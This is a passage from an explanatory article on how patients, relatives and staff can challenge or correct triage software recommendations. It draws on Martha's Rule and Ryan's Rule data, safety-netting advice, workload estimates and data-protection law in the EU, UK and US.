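
| Accepted low ratings | Patients | Sampled | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an important field empty | 2,000 | 200 | 4 | 40 |
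| With every important field complete | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 5 | 80 |

The estimated miss rate is 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. Dividing the five misses by the 400 sampled patients would give 1.25%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents patients with empty fields. With only five misses, even the weighted estimate is rough, and the hospital would need to pool several months of samples before comparing two versions of the tool.

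The reviewers also need information that the tool didn't have, which the first two panels of doctors in the Swiss symptom-checker study lacked. A phone call to the patient a few days later, or a search for hospital admissions in the following week, could show that somebody like the tired man was seriously ill.

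## How can patients and relatives get a recommendation changed?

If the tired man uses a symptom checker at home and it recommends a routine appointment, no clinician is there to override it. The only person who might notice his grey face is his daughter. She can ignore the tool and call an ambulance, but people consult these tools because they are unsure, so they may hesitate to contradict an official-looking answer. Patients and relatives need their own ways to correct the tool, while they are using it and afterwards.

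### Corrections during the assessment

Every screen should have a button for reaching a person, because someone who is struggling to breathe may never get to the last screen. Tapping the button should start a phone call or request a call-back, and the software should send the answers so far to whoever responds. Otherwise, the caller has to start again or may assume that the call handler already knows everything, as the coroner feared in Lee Armstrong's case. The screen should also show the expected wait, or the emergency number if nobody is on duty.

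A patient's daughter may not think a change in his colour is worth a phone call. A free-text box labelled "Something else is wrong" lets her type "Dad's gone a funny colour". Software can search the text for worrying phrases, but it won't recognise every description, so a named member of staff has to read each message within a set time. If nobody reads messages overnight, a notice above the box should warn users, so that a worried relative doesn't wait for a reply.

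Patients also give wrong answers. Suppose the man ticks "mild" for breathlessness, and his daughter then reminds him that he slept in a chair. In a branching tool, a different answer would have led to different questions, so the software can't just recalculate the result from the answers it has. It should keep the facts that still hold, such as his age, discard answers that no longer apply, and ask the questions it missed before making a new recommendation.

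A correction typed into a chatbot conversation may have too little effect if the model relies mainly on the chief complaint, as the models that Srirag and colleagues tested did. The researchers didn't test corrections, but starting a new assessment with the corrected facts in the first message may be safer.

People who can change their answers can keep changing them until they get the recommendation they want. Some will exaggerate to get an appointment. Others will play down a symptom to stay out of hospital, and playing down symptoms is more dangerous. As with staff overrides, the tool can immediately apply corrections that raise the urgency and hold those that lower it until a clinician has checked them.

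### Advice for when symptoms change

Safety-netting means telling a patient which changes should make them seek help again and how quickly. Roger Neighbour, a British GP, popularised the idea in *The Inner Consultation* (1987). He advised doctors to ask themselves what they expected to happen, how they would know if they were wrong, and what they would do then.

"Get help if you feel worse" is too vague for a man who has called himself "just tired" all day. More specific advice might look like this invented example:

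| If this happens | Do this |
|---|---|
| You have to stop for breath while talking, your face or lips turn grey or blue, or you faint | Call 999 now |
| You become breathless when you lie flat | Call 111 within the hour |
| You feel no better by 6pm | Call 111, even if nothing new has happened |
| The surgery hasn't phoned by noon tomorrow | Phone the surgery |

The 999 advice already applies to the tired man, so his daughter could notice the tool's mistake before she closed the app. The last row covers a failure by the service that most patients would otherwise have no reason to suspect until much later.

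A tool should also ask whether a hospital has already given the patient such instructions, which neither service did in Muluembet Yohanes's case.

Safety-netting relies on the patient to notice a change, so it works poorly for people who are becoming confused or who play down their symptoms. The tool can offer to text the advice to a relative as well. The service can also contact the patient at a set time to ask whether they feel better, the same or worse. It should triage patients again if they feel worse, or if they call before then because their symptoms have changed. If a patient doesn't reply, somebody should phone, because the patient may be unwell.

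### Martha's Rule in England

Patients in hospital have a better-documented way to challenge a decision. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in an English hospital. Her family had repeatedly warned staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Under Martha's Rule, ward staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. If patients, relatives or staff are worried that a patient is deteriorating and the team isn't responding, they can phone a dedicated number for an urgent review. *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that a suitably skilled clinician from outside the patient's regular team should assess the concern or quickly find the right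 specialist. The caller doesn't have to prove that something is wrong, but can't insist on a particular test or treatment.

NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) counts 19,177 calls from September 2024 to July 2026. The law firm gives the outcomes:

| Calls | Number | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Related to acute deterioration | 5,660 | 29.5% |
| Led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care | 749 | 3.9% |
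| Led to another change in treatment | 2,683 | 14.0% |

About 18% of calls led to a recorded transfer or change in treatment. The share that improved a patient's care may be higher, because many of the other calls concerned problems such as delayed tests or medicines, and the published figures don't show whether the call solved them.

Deterioration was the concern in 61% of staff calls to Martha’s Rule helplines (NHS England, *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*, 2026), compared with 29% of calls from relatives and carers and 20% of calls from patients (NHS England, *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026*, 2026). But relatives and carers call so much more often that by March 2026 they had made 2,814 calls about deterioration, compared with 1,153 by staff.

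The daily question also seems useful. Between June 2025 and March 2026 it prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of these led to a transfer or a change in treatment. That supports scheduled check-ins for people at home, although a text message is a weaker check than a nurse at the bedside.

### Ryan's Rule in Queensland

Queensland's scheme began in December 2013. It is named after Ryan Saunders, a young boy who died in hospital in 2007 after staff failed to act in time on his parents' concerns. Queensland Government's *Ryan's Rule* sets out three steps: talk to a nurse or doctor, then talk to the nurse in charge of the shift, then phone 13 HEALTH, a state health line, and request a review. Patients in emergency departments can use the scheme too. Queensland Health's *If something feels wrong, Ryan’s Rule gives patients a voice* adds that a patient can ask a nurse to make the call.

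A trained adviser who isn't a clinician answers Ryan's Rule calls and passes them to an independent senior clinician at the hospital, according to Clinical Excellence Queensland's *Development of Ryan's Rule*. At first the calls went to medical directors. The scheme worked better when the responding clinician was already on site, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Introducing Ryan’s Rule, the forerunner of Martha’s Rule*. Small or remote facilities may hold the review by video or phone, according to a government answer in the Queensland Parliament.

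*Ryan's Rule* (Gifford and Kennedy, 2024) reports 13,977 calls up to September 2024. In 2023 there was one call for every 719 episodes of care. Of the reviews between 2019 and 2023, 52% led to no change in the planned care. Staff changed the patient's medication after 10.7% of reviews, ordered further investigations or a procedure after 9.5%, and urgently escalated care after 2.7%. These shares can't be added together, because one review can have several outcomes. In a follow-up survey, 22% of patients said the review had not met their needs.

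One caller was a woman in early labour who felt that she was going to have a heart attack and that nobody was listening. Her blood pressure was 190/115 and had been high for several hours. It had met the hospital's criteria for an emergency call more than once, but the clinicians had put it down to anxiety. She and her baby did well after the review. Her case shows that letting patients call for a review can also catch mistakes when staff have the right measurements but dismiss them.

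### What hospital calls reveal about triage software

English hospitals already use a simple early warning score to detect deterioration, which triggers a review when it passes a set level. NHS England reports that hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026. The score would not have triggered a review in 1,816 of these cases (81%), but 1,248 of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

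People therefore often noticed problems that the score hadn't flagged. But staff usually respond when a score is high, so relatives have less reason to call, and the data leave out every patient for whom nobody phoned. The figures therefore don't show that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients. A change in treatment also doesn't prove that the patient would otherwise have come to harm, and NHS England itself advises interpreting the figures with caution.

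Unlike ward patients, people using a symptom checker haven't been examined by a clinician, so a relative's observation may add more to the information the tool has. But a clinician who responds by phone can't examine them either. The hospital figures don't measure how often people are right when they challenge a triage tool's advice, or whether challenging it improves the patient's health. Even in hospitals, it is still unclear whether Martha's Rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients. The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* aims to help answer that question.

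The children's early warning score that English emergency departments are introducing this winter is a closer model for software. LBC's *NHS A&Es roll out 'early warning system' to spot detereotating children's health* reports that concerns about a child can trigger immediate escalation even if the score is low. A triage tool could likewise let a parent's worry raise the urgency but never lower it, although worry alone was a weak predictor in the emergency-department study of feverish children.

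### Would an open route overload clinicians?

If everyone who dislikes a recommendation can reach a clinician, the tool may save clinicians little time. Staff in Queensland also feared trivial calls, but Gifford and Kennedy report that patients and families rarely misuse the scheme.

The number of calls in England is also modest. The record month, July 2026, had 1,678 calls across 221 hospital sites, or fewer than eight per site. When seven NHS trusts tested the scheme in emergency departments from September 2025 to March 2026, they received 69 calls, fewer than two a month per trust. NHS England says the pilot needed no extra clinical staff, and it plans to extend the scheme to every emergency department by March 2028.

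There are signs of strain, however. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care nurse says a local service used to receive five to ten calls a month. As Martha's Rule has become better known, more people have called about complaints, waiting times and other matters outside its purpose.

According to the Patient Safety Commissioner's account, calling under Ryan's Rule takes considerable assertiveness. This probably helps keep the number of calls down, so a one-tap button in an app could attract far more requests. NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026) records 2,266,618 triaged calls in July. The table shows how much clinician time would be needed if some of those callers asked for a review, assuming ten minutes for each.

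| Share of callers asking for a review | Reviews a month | Clinician hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 719, the Queensland rate | about 3,150 | about 525 |
| 1 in 100 | about 22,700 | about 3,800 |
| 1 in 20 | about 113,000 | about 18,900 |

If each full-time clinician did 130 hours of reviews a month, the whole country would need four clinicians at the Queensland rate and about 145 at a rate of 1 in 20. Many callers already speak to a clinician, so some of this work isn't new. People who can't get a review may fill in the form again or go to an emergency department, which also takes staff time.

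The objection applies most strongly to a button that sends every request straight to a clinician. A trained adviser could instead ask whether the patient has got worse or whether the tool has missed something, and send complaints about waiting times elsewhere. The adviser should pass any doubtful case to a clinician. A ten-minute review costs much less than an unnecessary emergency visit, so it can be worthwhile even if fewer than 1 in 21 requests come from a seriously ill patient.

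### People who need help to use the route

If patients and relatives have to be assertive to get a recommendation changed, confident people who speak the local language have an advantage. NIHR Policy Research Unit's *Martha's Rule in Action* describes an independent evaluation at three NHS trusts. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper, the interim findings are that callers and staff felt Martha's Rule amplified their voices, but that access needs to improve for people who find it harder to speak up.

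For people with limited English, the button for reaching a person should appear in their own language and connect them to an interpreter. A translated question is still hard to understand if the original phrase is obscure, as "a deathly colour" was for Roman Barr's father. A relative can interpret until the interpreter joins the call, but may soften or leave out embarrassing details.

People who read with difficulty need safety-netting advice in short sentences, preferably with a recording they can replay. They should also be able to leave a voice message instead of typing free text. A clinician or adviser can quickly check whether they have understood advice such as "call if you can't finish a sentence" by asking them to repeat the plan in their own words.

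People without internet access need a telephone line or a reception desk that feeds into the same queue as the app. If staff deal with online requests first, a sicker patient who phones may wait longer than a less sick one who used the app. A telephone line alone would exclude many deaf people, who need text or a video link to a sign-language interpreter.

Carers often have to speak for the patient. In the English data, relatives and carers made 280 of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, staff made the other 43, and the patients made none. A tool should record who is answering and ask carers how the patient's behaviour differs from usual. If a tired man ticks "mild" but his daughter reports that he can't finish a sentence, the tool should keep both answers and act on hers until a clinician has checked. The clinician can listen to her even if confidentiality may limit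 what they can tell her.

### Legal rights to review, explanation and correction

European and British data-protection law gives patients some rights over automated decisions. American law relies more on rules for healthcare providers.

| | Human review | Explanation | Correction of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for significant decisions made solely by software | Yes, for the same decisions | Yes, normally within one month |
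| UK | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Yes, for the same decisions | Yes, normally within one month |
| US | No general federal right | No general federal right | A right to request an amendment, normally with an answer within 60 days |

In the EU, patients' rights to challenge a recommendation come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 22, a person can ask for human intervention in an automated decision, give their point of view and contest the decision. It is unclear whether this covers triage advice that a patient is free to ignore, but the case is stronger for software that refuses someone an appointment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a triage rating that staff nearly always follow might count too.

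Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. Patients probably can't rely on it yet for triage, because the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It generally loosened the limits on automated decisions but kept stricter conditions for those that use health data. A receptionist quickly clicking to approve a recommendation may not count as meaningful human involvement, but the patient would rarely know how carefully anyone had reviewed it.

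Correcting a record also doesn't necessarily change the recommendation. A practice can correct the patient's answer about breathlessness but keep the original rating as an accurate record of what the software produced. Data-protection law doesn't clearly require the practice to triage the patient again, so the tool itself should do it.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets patients request amendments to their medical records and, if the provider refuses, add a statement of disagreement. The law covers healthcare providers and insurers but generally not a chatbot that someone uses independently. In California, messages about a patient's health that healthcare providers generate with AI must disclose the use of AI and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

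These deadlines are all too long for a patient who may deteriorate within the hour. The American law that helps most in an emergency is the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986. It requires almost every hospital with an emergency department to give a medical screening examination to anyone who arrives and asks for care, and a triage rating doesn't count as one. Patients keep this right even if a symptom checker advised them to stay at home. But the act sets no maximum wait, so a low rating at the hospital's own triage desk can still delay the examination for hours.
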